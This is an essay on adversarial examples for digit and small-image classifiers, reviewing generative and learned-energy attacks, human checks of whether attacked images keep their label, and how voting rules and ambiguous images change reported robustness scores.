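In *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018) generated images from scratch instead of altering existing ones. They used a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator learns to produce images that a second network cannot distinguish from real ones. Their generator $g(z,y)$ takes a random code $z$ and a requested digit $y$. An auxiliary classifier $c$ is trained alongside it to classify the digits.

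To make an image of source digit $s$ that the attacked classifier calls $t$, the search starts at a random code $z^0$ and adjusts $z$ to minimise

$$-\log f(t \mid g(z,s)) \;+\; \lambda_1\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max\bigl(|z_i - z_i^0| - r,\ 0\bigr) \;-\; \lambda_2 \log c(s \mid g(z,s)).$$

Here $f(t \mid \cdot)$ is the probability that the attacked classifier assigns to the target, and $m$ is the length of the code. The first term rewards a high probability for the target. The second penalises codes that move more than $r$ from the starting code, which keeps the images varied. The third penalises images that the auxiliary classifier does not classify as $s$. If the search ends without an image that the attacked classifier labels as $t$, it starts again from a new code.

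The third term protects the digit most directly, but Song and colleagues used it only on SVHN and on photographs of faces. In all their MNIST attacks, they set $\lambda_2$ to zero and relied on the generator to produce the specified digit.

Five Mechanical Turk workers labelled each image as a digit or "N/A", and the majority decided. In a trial on ordinary MNIST digits, 99.6% of the majority votes matched MNIST's own labels.

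| Classifier under attack | Wrong answer sought | Images voted the source digit |
|---|---|---|
| First certified classifier, MNIST | any | 86.6% |
| Second certified classifier, MNIST | any | 88.8% |
| Mądry and colleagues' network, MNIST | chosen target | 85.2% |
| Adversarially trained network, SVHN | chosen target | 84.2% |

The percentages that Song and colleagues call success rates measure how well the generator preserved the digit. They don't measure how easy the classifier was to fool, because the search kept only images that fooled it. The 85.2% therefore isn't comparable with the 10.4% success rate of the best published pixel attack on Mądry and colleagues' network, which is the share of test digits on which that attack worked.

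The results are also consistent with the certificates. The stronger certified classifier has a proof for 94.2% of MNIST test digits at a budget of 0.1, but each proof covers only images within 0.1 of its test digit. A generated digit may be farther than that from every test digit, and Song and colleagues say they have not broken the defence.

### Images that lost the vote

Between 11% and 16% of the images in the table lost the vote, and Song and colleagues count them as failed attacks. Many were meant to be 1s. In the attacks on the two certified classifiers, workers confirmed only 48.3% and 57.3% of the intended 1s, but at least 80% of every other digit. A few added strokes can turn a 1 into a 7 or a 4, as in Tramèr and colleagues' attack.

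An attack was deflected if workers see the digit that the classifier predicted. But if they see a 7 and the classifier predicts "4", the classifier is wrong. By Song and colleagues' own definition, any image on which people and the classifier disagree is an adversarial example, so their success rates leave out some of the classifier's errors.

They also removed the images that lost the vote, then tested whether the rest fooled other classifiers. An ordinarily trained network with the same design as Mądry and colleagues' classified 95.1% of the remaining digits correctly, and the two certified classifiers got 77.1% and 84.3% right. These scores support the workers' judgement that the digits were readable, and suggest that most of the images exploited weaknesses particular to the attacked network.

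In a second version of the attack, Song and colleagues added noise of up to 0.3 per pixel to the MNIST images. Workers confirmed about as many as before, 85.0%, but four of the five other classifiers did worse on the confirmed images. The second certified classifier dropped the most, from 84.3% to 63.0%, while the first improved slightly, from 77.1% to 78.1%. On SVHN, noise of up to 0.03 raised the confirmed share from 84.2% to 91.6%, probably because the noise helped fool the network, so the digit itself had to change less.

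A majority vote can obscure how much the workers disagreed. All five agreed on only a little over 40% to 50% of the generated images, depending on the data set. Careless answers may explain part of this. If each worker independently misread 7.5% of clean digits, the majority would still be right 99.6% of the time, but all five would be right on only 68% of images. Agreement on the generated images was lower than that, which suggests that some of them were ambiguous.

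Song and colleagues offer a mathematical reason to expect the classifier, not the generator, to be at fault when the two disagree. They consider a random matrix $W$ that turns $m$ inputs into $n$ outputs, with independent entries no larger than $K$. If each input moves by at most $r$, then with probability $1-\delta$ the average change in an output is at most

$$4rK\sqrt{\frac{m\,(m\log 2 + \log\frac{1}{\delta})}{n}} + rKm.$$

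This limit grows with the number of inputs and shrinks with the number of outputs. A generator should therefore be more stable than a classifier, because it turns a short code into many pixels, while a classifier turns many pixels into ten scores.

However, trained networks are not random matrices, and Song and colleagues acknowledge that they have not proved the result for non-linear functions. The search also selects codes for which the classifier's label differs from the intended digit. This can happen because the classifier misreads a 1 or because the generator draws a 7 instead of a 1, which may be why so many of the intended 1s failed.

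### A learned substitute for distance

Zhang and Wischik start from a real digit. As described earlier, they treat an attack as sampling from a product of two factors, one favouring images that the classifier assigns to the target and the other favouring images close to the original. Their alternative keeps the first factor and replaces the distance in the second:

$$p(x') \ \propto\ e^{-c_2\, g(x')} \times e^{-c_1 E(x';\,x)}.$$

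Here $g$ is Carlini and Wagner's penalty, not Song and colleagues' generator. The energy $E$ is the output of a network trained on altered copies of the single image $x$, and it is low for images that resemble those copies.

The attacker chooses alterations that should leave the digit's meaning unchanged. For MNIST, Zhang and Wischik used rotation, scaling and local warping. For SVHN, they used warping and changes in brightness and hue. To warp an image, they placed a 5-by-5 grid of points on it, moved each point at random and smoothly bent the image to match the moved points.

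For each original image and target, the attack then works as follows.

1. Draw 2,000 samples from the distribution above.
2. Reject every sample that does not fool the classifier.
3. Rank the rest by the probability that a second classifier gives to the source digit, and keep the top share.
4. From these, keep the 100 with the lowest energy.

The third step makes up for a weakness in the energy model. When Zhang and Wischik attacked a 0 with 1 as the target, some of the lowest-energy images looked poor. The second classifier often gave such images a low probability of being a 0, so Zhang and Wischik used that probability as a filter.

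They tested the method on one image of each digit from each data set, targeting each of the other nine digits in turn. Five people labelled each resulting image, and the majority label matched the source digit for 96.2% of the MNIST images and 86.3% of the SVHN images. Averaging their results for each source digit shows which digits lost their meaning in the attack.

| Source digit | MNIST: average | MNIST: lowest (target) | SVHN: average | SVHN: lowest (target) |
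|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9% | 99% (1) | 54.8% | 19% (5) |
| 1 | 100% | 100% (all) | 80.4% | 31% (9) |
| 2 | 99.7% | 97% (5) | 98.4% | 97% (0 and 6) |
| 3 | 98.2% | 84% (0) | 98.4% | 95% (0) |
| 4 | 93.6% | 80% (5) | 95.1% | 87% (0) |
| 5 | 90.0% | 75% (0) | 100% | 100% (all) |
| 6 | 98.7% | 95% (7) | 91.1% | 62% (3) |
| 7 | 99.8% | 98% (0) | 52.1% | 4% (2) |
| 8 | 90.1% | 69% (5) | 97.3% | 91% (0) |
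| 9 | 91.9% | 71% (5) | 95.7% | 76% (6) |

On SVHN, the 0 and the 7 caused most of the failures, while the other eight digits averaged 94.6%. With only one image per digit, nobody can tell whether 7s are difficult in general or this 7 was unusually faint or badly cropped. Labelling 9,000 attacked images does not help, because they all come from ten originals.

When the attack's target for a 7 was 2, people saw a 7 in only 4 of the 100 final images. The filter could not prevent this, because it keeps the best-ranked samples even when all of them are bad. A fixed threshold would have rejected them, but it would have left some pairs of source and target digits with few or no images.

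Zhang and Wischik acknowledge that their method cannot entirely prevent the digit from drifting towards the target, and show this drift in a 7 attacked with 9 as the target. They limit the drift by using Carlini and Wagner's penalty instead of cross-entropy.

A later version of the work, *Constructing Semantics-Aware Adversarial Examples with a Probabilistic Perspective* (Zhang, Zhang and Wischik, 2024), explains that some drift remains because images likely under both factors can carry features of both digits. Allowing a wider range of warps gives the attacker more ways to fool the classifier but also more ways to change the digit. For example, a 4 whose open top has been warped shut looks like a 9.

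### Comparing attacks at equal readability

The digit experiments in the 2024 version cover only MNIST, but they use 200 original images instead of ten. Zhang, Zhang and Wischik tuned four attacks so that about 90% of each attack's images kept their meaning, then compared how often the images fooled classifiers. This is fairer than comparing the attacks at equal pixel distance, because no attack can gain by turning more of its images into the target digit. Five people named the digits, with ten seconds per image.

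All four attacks targeted an adversarially trained network designed by Mądry and colleagues. The last two columns show how often the same images fooled other classifiers.

| Attack | Read as the source digit | Fooled the attacked network | Fooled the same design, ordinary training | Fooled a certified classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, l2 | 88.4% | 25.3% | 15.1% | 10.7% |
| Sampling with an l2 distance | 89.3% | 30.2% | 17.4% | 12.3% |
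| Moving pixels sideways (stAdv) | 90.1% | 29.4% | 16.3% | 20.8% |
| Sampling with the learned model | 92.6% | 100% | 61.4% | 39.2% |

The 100% is guaranteed because the method rejects samples that don't fool the network. The other rows include failed attacks. At least 13.7% of the PGD images both fooled the network and kept their digit, since $88.4 + 25.3 - 100 = 13.7$. So between 54% and 100% of the PGD images that fooled the network kept their digit.

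Rejecting failures may also explain much of the learned model's advantage on other classifiers. If every PGD image that fooled the ordinarily trained network had also fooled the attacked one, 60% of the successful PGD images would have transferred to the ordinarily trained network, almost the same as the learned model's 61.4%. But an attacker is free to discard failures, and the learned model still produces a much higher share of images that are readable and fool the attacked network, about 93 in 100 against at most 25 for PGD.

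The l2 attacks, in which the target's shadow appeared on the digit, left open whether an attack must change the digit to fool an adversarially trained network. These results show that it need not, because this network misreads many altered digits that people still read as the source. However, the altered digits may be far from their originals in pixel distance, so they do not show that readable adversarial examples exist within any particular l2 budget.

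### Checking generated digits automatically

Software engineers who generate images to test a classifier have a similar problem, and they have tried to automate the human check. Riccio and Tonella compared people's judgements with the results of two programs, DAIV and SelfOracle. Both programs use a variational autoencoder trained on the classifier's training images, and reject a test image as invalid if the autoencoder reconstructs it badly. DAIV sets its threshold for rejection using images from an unrelated data set, while SelfOracle sets it so that the program would wrongly reject a chosen small share of ordinary images.

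Across MNIST, SVHN and ImageNet, the programs agreed with people 78% of the time on whether an image was valid, which Riccio and Tonella call a good match. On digits, however, the shares of images that people judged valid imply that a program that accepted every image would have agreed with people more often.

| Method | Agreement on MNIST | Agreement on SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| DAIV | 67% | 70% |
| SelfOracle | 83% | 76% |
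| Accepting every image | 96% | 81% |

On MNIST, people judged 19 images invalid, and both programs accepted all 19. People could read every image that either program rejected. Most of the rejected images came from tools that alter pixels directly, which can leave the background slightly grey. The programs were trained on digits with pure black backgrounds, so they rejected images with a different background even when the digit was clear.

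Neither program checks whether the digit has changed. Both accepted all the SVHN images from Sinvad, although few of them still showed the original digit. On MNIST, only 58% and 54% of the valid images from the two tools that use generative networks kept their label, compared with 92% to 99% for the other three tools.

Later studies have mostly kept people involved in checking the images. *XMutant* (2025) uses SelfOracle on generated MNIST digits but also asks people which digit they see, to check both validity and the label. *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* (2025) combines several measures of image similarity with active learning, in which people label selected examples as the program learns. This reduces the human work but does not remove it. The paper reports an average accuracy gain of at least 12.9% over earlier validators.

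People sometimes reject images that pass an automatic screen. Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, generated MNIST digits near a classifier's boundary and screened them by the classifier's confidence and by similarity to the starting image. People reviewed 25 of the images that passed for each setting and accepted between 44% and 80% of them.

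The best setting moved each internal code $w$ towards the average code $\bar w$, using

$$w' = \bar w + \psi\,(w - \bar w)$$

with $\psi = 0.6$. Codes near the average give more typical digits, but also less varied ones. With 25 images per setting, the difference between 44% and 80% is only nine images, so the exact best value of $\psi$ is uncertain.

### Why the success rates differ so much

Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, tested variational autoencoders, GANs and diffusion models. Because automatic validators ignore the label, two people judged each image instead, choosing a digit or "Not a handwritten digit/house number". Each generator started with 100 images per data set. A genetic search altered the images' codes at random, kept the most promising ones and combined them until the classifier gave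 a wrong answer.

Adding up the results for the three generators and two initial step sizes gives these totals.

| Data set | Images the classifier got "wrong" | People judged them valid | Valid and still the starting digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 338 | 203 (60%) | 103 (30%) |
| SVHN | 379 | 132 (35%) | 54 (14%) |

On SVHN, a tester who trusted the starting labels would have counted 379 errors, but two human judges confirmed only 54 of them. In the rest, the judges saw a different digit, saw no digit or disagreed with each other. No generator produced more than 15 valid, label-preserving errors from its 100 starting images.

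That 14% is far below the 84% that Song and colleagues reported for SVHN, although both studies searched the codes of generative networks. The search methods may explain part of the gap. Song and colleagues followed the classifier's gradient, penalised codes that moved far from the start and, on SVHN, used an auxiliary classifier to preserve the digit. Maryam and colleagues used no gradients and doubled the size of the random changes whenever the search stalled, so their codes may have moved much further from the start.

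Their own comparison gives this explanation only mixed support. With a diffusion model on SVHN, a larger initial step reduced the label-preserving images from 15 of 66 to 4 of 95, but they found no clear harm from larger steps across all the generators. The voting rules also differed, with Song and colleagues requiring a majority of five votes, while Maryam and colleagues excluded any image on which one judge saw a digit and the other did not. Nobody seems to have compared the two searches on the same classifier with the same judges.

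### Blind spots of the generator and the filter

A generator can draw only the kinds of digit it has learned, and the learned energy model covers only the alterations its designer chose. If a search finds no readable digit that fools a classifier, a search with another generator or set of warps might still find one. These methods can therefore show that a classifier fails, but they cannot replace robust accuracy with a score over a fixed set of permitted images.

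Zhang and Wischik's method can also miss valid attacks, because it uses a second classifier to favour images that this classifier gets right and the attacked network gets wrong. A digit that is clear to people but fools both networks ranks low and may never reach the human judges, although it would expose a more widespread weakness. An image that the second classifier wrongly classifies as the source digit can pass the filter, so people still have to check the selected images.

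It is also unclear how many of a classifier's errors the attack causes. A rotated, warped or newly generated digit may be unlike anything in the training set, so the classifier might misread it even without a search for errors. Song and colleagues say their attack exploits covariate shift, a difference between the distributions of the training and test images. They also trained their generator on the test sets and SVHN's extra images, while the classifiers learned only from the training sets. Testing the same classifiers on randomly generated digits, without the search, would show how many errors come from unfamiliar images alone.

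All these methods search only for images on which the classifier changes its answer and people do not, so they miss invariance errors. A classifier could resist every attack in this section and still make the errors that Tramèr and colleagues found in the certified network.

Zhang, Zhang and Wischik expect that a designer who knew about their attack could train a classifier on its images, but that an attacker could then choose alterations the designer had not anticipated. They compare this contest to rock-paper-scissors. They add that training on every known kind of alteration would not easily solve this, because training data far from the original digits tends to lower accuracy on ordinary ones.

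## How should a robustness score count ambiguous images?

Attacks that preserve a digit's meaning can't replace robust accuracy, so most studies still report robust accuracy within a pixel budget. Some of the attacked images in these studies will show a new digit or one that people cannot agree on. The score depends on whether researchers count those images as failures, count them as successes or leave them out.

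### An invented example

As a hypothetical example, suppose a classifier labels 100 test images correctly, and a targeted attack then makes it label 40 of them as the target digit. People who look at those 40 attacked images read 25 as the source digit and 10 as the target, and disagree about the other 5.

The usual score counts all 40 images as failures, which gives 60 out of 100, or 60%. In the grid of outcomes described earlier, only 25 are genuine failures. Researchers could keep the other 15 in the test set without counting them as failures, which gives 75 out of 100, or 75%, or they could drop them from the test set, which gives 60 out of 85, or 70.6%. A phrase like "excluding invalid images" could describe either calculation.

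The 75% is only an upper bound. The correction is meant to measure the share of images for which the budget contains no label-preserving failure at all:

$$K_\varepsilon(f) = \Pr\bigl(\text{no } \delta \text{ with } \|\delta\| \le \varepsilon \text{ gives } \mathcal{O}(x+\delta) = y \text{ and } f(x+\delta) \neq y\bigr).$$

Attack programs usually move on to the next image after their first success. If that success turned a 3 into a 5, the program hasn't searched the rest of the budget for an altered 3 that still looks like a 3 but that the classifier gets wrong. If a second search found such an image for all 15 originals, the corrected score would fall back to 60%.

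So far, people have looked only at the 40 images on which the classifier changed its answer. It kept the source digit on the other 60, and the score counts those answers as correct although no one has checked them. If people read 6 of those 60 images as another digit, the classifier has made 6 invariance errors, and its score counting both kinds of error is 69%.

A search aimed at changing the digit would probably find more. In the study by Tramèr and colleagues, a person with an image editor changed 26% of MNIST digits at a budget of 0.3. If an attacker could do the same to a quarter of the 60 and the classifier kept its old answer each time, that would add 15 errors and bring the score back to 60%. Checking only the failures misses these errors, so it can raise a score but never lower it.

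Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, used 50,000 unaltered ImageNet photographs that people had relabelled from scratch. About 11% of the original labels were wrong, compared with 61% among the images that all 66 tested classifiers got wrong. Anyone who rechecks only a classifier's failures will therefore find many wrong labels, but will miss the images where the classifier was marked correct for giving the same wrong label.

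### A correction on CIFAR-10

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues seem to have made the largest correction of this kind in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They had trained a CIFAR-10 network that kept 73.71% accuracy, then a record, at a budget of 8/255 under AutoAttack, a standard series of four attacks. The network still failed on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the team and GPT-4, a general-purpose AI model, labelled these images, and each labeller also stated high or low confidence.

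Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that people would label 90.46% of all the attacked images correctly. Nobody labelled the 7,371 images that the network got right, and the estimate assumes that people would make no mistakes on them.

The attack caused only part of that 10%. The three people's average accuracy on the 2,629 failures works out at about 64%, which was 25% lower than on the clean versions. They must therefore have misread about 11% of the clean versions if the 25% is in percentage points, or about 15% if it is relative. Those errors account for 3 or 4 of the 10 percentage points.

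The team counted an image as still valid if at least two of the four labellers labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. Requiring high confidence from a single labeller prevents a lucky guess from making an image valid. By this rule, 727 of the 2,629 images were invalid. On 39% of those, the network and a majority of the labellers gave the same wrong answer. The rest showed no clear object.

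| Outcome | Images | Share of the network's failures |
|---|---|---|
| Valid, so a genuine failure | 1,902 | 72% |
| People and network misled in the same way | about 284 | 11% |
| No clear object | about 443 | 17% |

Dropping the 727 invalid images from the test set raised the network's score from 73.71% to 79.49% (7,371 out of 9,273). Keeping them without counting them as failures would have given 80.98%. Either way, most of the failures remain. The network still got about one in five of the valid images wrong, while estimated human accuracy on them was 96.46%.

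The revised score is biased upward, as in the invented example, because AutoAttack supplied only one altered version of each image. A different change within 8/255 might have fooled the network while leaving the object clear. No one checked whether some of the 7,371 successes had changed class, either.

The lenient voting rule has the opposite effect, because one confident labeller could make an image valid even if the other three saw something else. Some of the 727 may also have had wrong labels before the attack. Guo reports that the most common human answer differs from the official label on 0.8% of CIFAR-10 test images (about 80), and an accurate network would fail on most of them.

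Bartoldson and colleagues found that the 90% human figure closely matches the ceiling they had separately predicted for networks. They had measured how robustness grows with the size of the network and the amount and quality of its training data, and extrapolated that it would level off near 90% even with unlimited computing. They attribute that ceiling to images that no longer show their original class. The match may be partly a coincidence, though, because the human figure depends on which images fooled one particular network. A better network would fail on different images, which people might find harder or easier.

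### Voting rules

The count of 727 would change under another voting rule, and digit studies have used several. Qin and colleagues required five identical labels, while Tramèr and colleagues required 70% agreement. Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, define label preservation by the most common answer. With $P_H(c \mid x)$ for the share of people who give image $x$ the label $c$, an attacked image $x'$ keeps its label if

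$$\arg\max_c P_H(c \mid x') = \arg\max_c P_H(c \mid x).$$

Under this plurality rule, the answer with the most votes wins, even without a majority. Fazlija and colleagues apply it only to original images that have exactly one correct label and that the classifier gets right. Otherwise, an attacker could claim success by moving the classifier from one acceptable answer to another.

Another invented example shows how much the rule matters. An attack alters a 3 to make the classifier answer "5", and it succeeds. Ten people label the altered image. Three are sure it is a 3, five think it is a 5 but are unsure, and two choose "no digit". Suppose those two would guess 5 and say they were unsure if the form did not offer "no digit". A sure vote counts as 1 and an unsure vote as 0.5.

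| Rule | "No digit" offered | "No digit" not offered |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | undecidable | undecidable |
| 70% agreement | undecidable | deflected attack |
| Plurality | deflected attack | deflected attack |
| Confidence-weighted vote | genuine failure (3 against 2.5) | deflected attack (3.5 against 3) |
| One sure vote for the source is enough | genuine failure | genuine failure |
| Full distribution of votes | classifier earns 50% of a correct answer | classifier earns 70% of a correct answer |

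The same people looking at the same image can therefore lead to the classifier being scored as right, wrong or impossible to judge. Two guesses can reverse the confidence-weighted verdict, which is a good reason to let people answer "no digit".

Each rule also has a weakness. Unanimity discards an image because of one careless answer, and it becomes stricter as the number of labellers grows. Plurality assigns a label unless there is a tie, even if only three labellers in ten chose it. Weighting answers by confidence helps if labellers judge their own certainty well, but it gives a labeller who is always sure twice the influence of one who is always cautious.

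A researcher who fixes the rule before collecting votes at least can't choose the most flattering one afterwards. Reporting the disputed images separately also helps, because it shows readers how much the score depends on the rule. In the example of 100 images, the corrected score is 70% if the 5 disputed images count as failures and 75% if they do not.

### When "the image changed" becomes an excuse

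If a robustness score corrects for images that an attack has turned into a different digit, defenders can contest any successful attack. They can say, for example, that the classifier answered "5" because the image had become a 5. That claim can be hard to judge, as a dispute over a defence for small photographs shows.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, built a multi-resolution self-ensemble. They gave a network several copies of each image at different resolutions, with random noise and small shifts added. A voting rule combined predictions from several of the network's layers so that no single overconfident layer could decide the answer. They reported accuracies of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar data set with 100 classes, under AutoAttack at 8/255 and without adversarial training.

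Attacks on this network produced recognisable pictures of the target class. Fort and Lakshminarayanan hypothesise that a model whose adversarial attacks typically make sense to people will also be robust.

A few months later, Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*, reported that a stronger attack reduced the defence's accuracy to almost zero. They argued that the defence had looked strong because it masked its gradients, which left gradient attacks such as PGD without a useful direction to follow.

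However, Fort (2025) explains in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* that the attackers' code had a bug. The attack ran for up to 20 rounds, and each round measured its budget from the previous round's output instead of the original image, so the change could reach about 16/255 after two rounds and 160/255 after twenty. The attackers confirmed the mistake and fixed it in a revised version from February 2025, where they report accuracies of 11% on CIFAR-10 and 14% on CIFAR-100.

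Fort tested a larger version of the network with a correctly bounded attack and reported a preliminary accuracy of more than 20% on CIFAR-100. That is higher than 14%, but apparently still far below the original 48%. Fort also argues that the usual score is too harsh because successful attacks on this network often change what people see.

The evidence for this is a demonstration during a lecture in November 2024, for which Fort gives no counts. The audience saw two attacked images and a limited set of classes. They called an altered house a road and an altered sea a mountain, as the network had.

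Two clear examples show that a change of 8/255 can alter what people see, but not how often it does. The limited choice of answers may also have influenced the audience, as it influenced participants in Dujmović and colleagues' experiment, and people in a lecture hall may follow each other's answers.

For changed images to explain the whole drop in score from 72% to 11% on CIFAR-10, 61 of every 89 failures, or 69%, would have to be images that no longer show their original class. Bartoldson and colleagues found this share to be 28% at the same budget. On CIFAR-100, the drop from 48% to 14% would require 34 of every 86 failures, or 40%. These comparisons are rough because the high and low scores come from different versions of the defence. Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues found that some of their attacked images looked changed, but others did not, and those are genuine failures.

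Some attacks can also produce images that look like the target even when the defence is weak. Fort and Lakshminarayanan found that even attacks on ordinary networks produce recognisable pictures if the attacker builds the perturbation by adding up patterns at several resolutions. The look of an attacked image is therefore poor evidence that the network is robust.

Masked gradients can have a similar effect. A network may be vulnerable to faint noise that a gradient attack cannot find, so the attack succeeds only when it makes a broad, visible change. People then see the target class in those images, although a better attack would have left the original object clear.

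Further tests can distinguish a real change of class from a weak defence. When people read an attacked image as the target class, the tester can look for the smallest perturbation that still fools the network and show people that version. If they read it as the source class, the network has failed on that image. The tester can also attack an ordinary network with the same budget, as Qin and colleagues did on SVHN, and compare how often people see the target class in each set of images. Labellers should choose from all the classes or "none of these", without knowing which class the attacker was targeting.

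If people can still read a changed image but the model misclassifies it, the model is not robust on the original image. Failing to find such an image only makes robustness more likely, so a defence's changed images should count in its favour only after it has survived attacks from people trying to break it.

### Smaller budgets and accuracy curves

Researchers could avoid much of this by choosing budgets too small to change a digit, but it is hard to know how small that is. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, suggest looking at the distances between classes in the data. In a sample of 10,000 MNIST images, the smallest l-infinity distance between two different digits was 0.88. For CIFAR-10 it was 0.27, and for a set of German traffic signs only 0.07. They conclude that robustness at 0.3 is reasonable to demand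 on MNIST but impossible on the traffic signs.

These figures, like the class distances discussed earlier, can rule out a budget that is plainly too large, but they can't show that a smaller one is safe. A single budget small enough to protect every digit would also exclude many harmless changes.

A separate budget for each image would waste less. On SVHN, for instance, the budget could be a quarter of the contrast between a digit and its wall. By the arithmetic given earlier, the old strokes would then keep at least half their contrast, and new strokes on an even wall could reach at most half the original contrast. A digit 32 levels lighter than its wall would have a budget of 8 levels, and a white-on-black MNIST digit would have a budget of 0.25. No published benchmark seems to work this way. Setting budgets like this would not protect every digit, since faint strokes that close the gaps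 in a 3 may be enough to suggest an 8.

Some training methods already vary the budget within an image. Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, forbid changes to the regions that a person or another network marks as important and allow the full budget elsewhere. On a digit, this would stop an attacker from erasing strokes but not from adding them, unless the protected region also included the places where a new stroke could change the digit.

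Another remedy is to report accuracy at many budgets. Let $d(x)$ be the size of the smallest perturbation that an attack finds to fool the classifier on image $x$. The curve

$$\rho(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\{d(x^{(j)}) > \varepsilon\}$$

then gives the robust accuracy at every budget. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini and colleagues (2019) recommend extending it until accuracy reaches 0%. This also tests the attack. Since any classifier fails once an attacker can turn every image grey, a curve that stays above zero at such a budget means that the attack is not working properly.

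Curves prevent a convenient choice of budget from deciding which classifier looks best. In Schott and colleagues' results, a ranking on MNIST reversed between budgets of 0.3 and 0.35. Risse and colleagues compared four robust training methods on CIFAR-10 and found that standard adversarial training had the lowest error (38%) at 1/255 and the highest (92%) at 8/255. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) reports that changing the budget moved 17 CIFAR-10 defences by at least five places in an l2 ranking.

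Scionis and colleagues score defences with an index that covers a range of budgets instead of a single one. They plot the best accuracy that any tested defence reaches at each budget, and rank each defence by the gap between its own curve and that one. The index still counts the original label as correct at every budget. On MNIST, it would include large budgets at which people often see another digit, and a classifier that ignored the change would get a better score.

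A second curve would expose this. Let $h(\varepsilon)$ be the share of test images that no permitted change can turn into another digit. Wherever $\rho(\varepsilon)$ is the true robust accuracy and is higher than $h(\varepsilon)$, the arithmetic used earlier for the certified classifier applies, and the classifier must make invariance errors on at least

$$\rho(\varepsilon) - h(\varepsilon)$$

of the images. Measuring $h$ at even a few budgets would take a lot of human work, but researchers would need to do it only once for each data set and norm, because it does not depend on the classifier.

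### Human checks and soft labels

Researchers don't have to check every successful attack by hand. A random sample of 400 gives the share of changed digits with a margin of error of about 5 percentage points. A second sample, drawn from the attacks that failed, would give a first estimate of the invariance errors.

*DecisionRobust* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on text models, shows what the results could look like. It gives each attack success rate before and after a check that the altered text keeps its meaning. The rates below are for SST-2, a set of film-review sentences, using attacks made against one model and then tried on two others.

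| Model | All successes | Successes that passed the check |
|---|---|---|
| AutoTrust | 75.5% | 24.5% |
| KEV | 70.2% | 34.0% |

AutoTrust looks weaker than the other model before the check and stronger after it, so a correction can change the models' ranking as well as their scores. This test has only 50 sentences, so the difference between the two models could be due to chance.

The question put to human raters has to be about the label, because people can easily notice an alteration and still name the right object. In the SCOOTER study, 346 people rated whether photographs looked modified, and none of the six attacks tested went unnoticed. Redgrave and Czajka similarly asked people whether pictures of birds had been altered. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports a more useful test, in which six people classified photographs behind geometric patterns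 into ten classes. More than 93% of their answers were correct at every difficulty level, so most of those attacks had left the class readable. Such a test would also benefit from the precautions of Fazlija and colleagues, who screen for colour blindness, check that participants understand the task and calculate in advance how many people they need.

Soft labels remove the need for a voting rule. The score is the average share of people who agree with the classifier about the attacked image:

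$$S(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} P_H\bigl(f(x'^{(j)}) \mid x'^{(j)}\bigr).$$

In the example of 100 images, suppose that people split evenly between source and target on the 5 disputed images and still see the source on the 60 where the attack failed. The classifier gets 60 points for the failed attacks, 10 for the images that people read as the target, and 2.5 for the disputed ones, for a score of 72.5%. No classifier could score more than 97.5% on these images, because any answer to an evenly split image gets at most half a point.

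Estimating the score also takes only one randomly chosen person's answer per image. Over a large test set, these answers give the right average, although they can't show which images are ambiguous. Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, similarly found that a single answer per example worked as well as the full distribution when they adjusted classifiers' confidence to match people's answers.

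Tao and colleagues also show the danger of using only the majority label. In a simulated problem, people split 70 to 30 on one group of examples. Adjusting the classifier's confidence to majority labels reduced its calibration error against those labels from 3.25% to 1.11%, but raised its error against the full range of answers from 6.26% to 9.64%. They did not test attacked digits. A soft label also describes only the image that an attack found, so it does not solve the problem of the unsearched budget.

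### What recent digit papers report

Ordinary robustness papers use few of these remedies. Risse and colleagues found that 12 of 22 papers from three major machine-learning conferences in 2019 and 2020 gave results for only one budget. *Feature Statistics with Uncertainty Help Adversarial Robustness* (2025) still uses one budget per data set, 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for SVHN. Its defence raises an ordinarily trained MNIST network's accuracy under several attacks from less than 1% to more than 80%. Because this gain is so large and was achieved without adversarial training, it would be especially useful to know what people see in the images the network still misclassifies, and whether outside researchers can find more of them.

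Other recent papers also judge predictions against the original label. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports SVHN accuracy under PGD and AutoAttack. *Systematic Evaluation of Robustness in Fine-tuned Models* (2026) attacks MNIST and SVHN classifiers by raising their loss on the original label.

*Evasion Attacks* (2026) gives accuracy curves for MNIST at seven budgets from 0 to 0.3. But its PGD attack takes 20 steps of size 0.01, so it can move a pixel by at most 0.2 from its starting value. Unless the attack begins at a random point, the result reported for 0.3 is actually for a budget of 0.2. The study also includes a visual check that the classifier handles clean digits sensibly. Repeating that check on attacked digits, with people naming what they see, would be a small addition.

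On SVHN, *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* comes closer to sorting the successful attacks. It scores each one to identify "adversarial bugs", which make up a large share of them when perturbations are small. But the score is computed from networks, so it doesn't show whether a person would still read the original digit.

Human checks are more common in studies of software-testing tools, such as *XMutant* and the work by Merabishvili and colleagues. None of the robustness papers on digits from 2025 and 2026 seems to report a score corrected for changed digits or a count of invariance errors.
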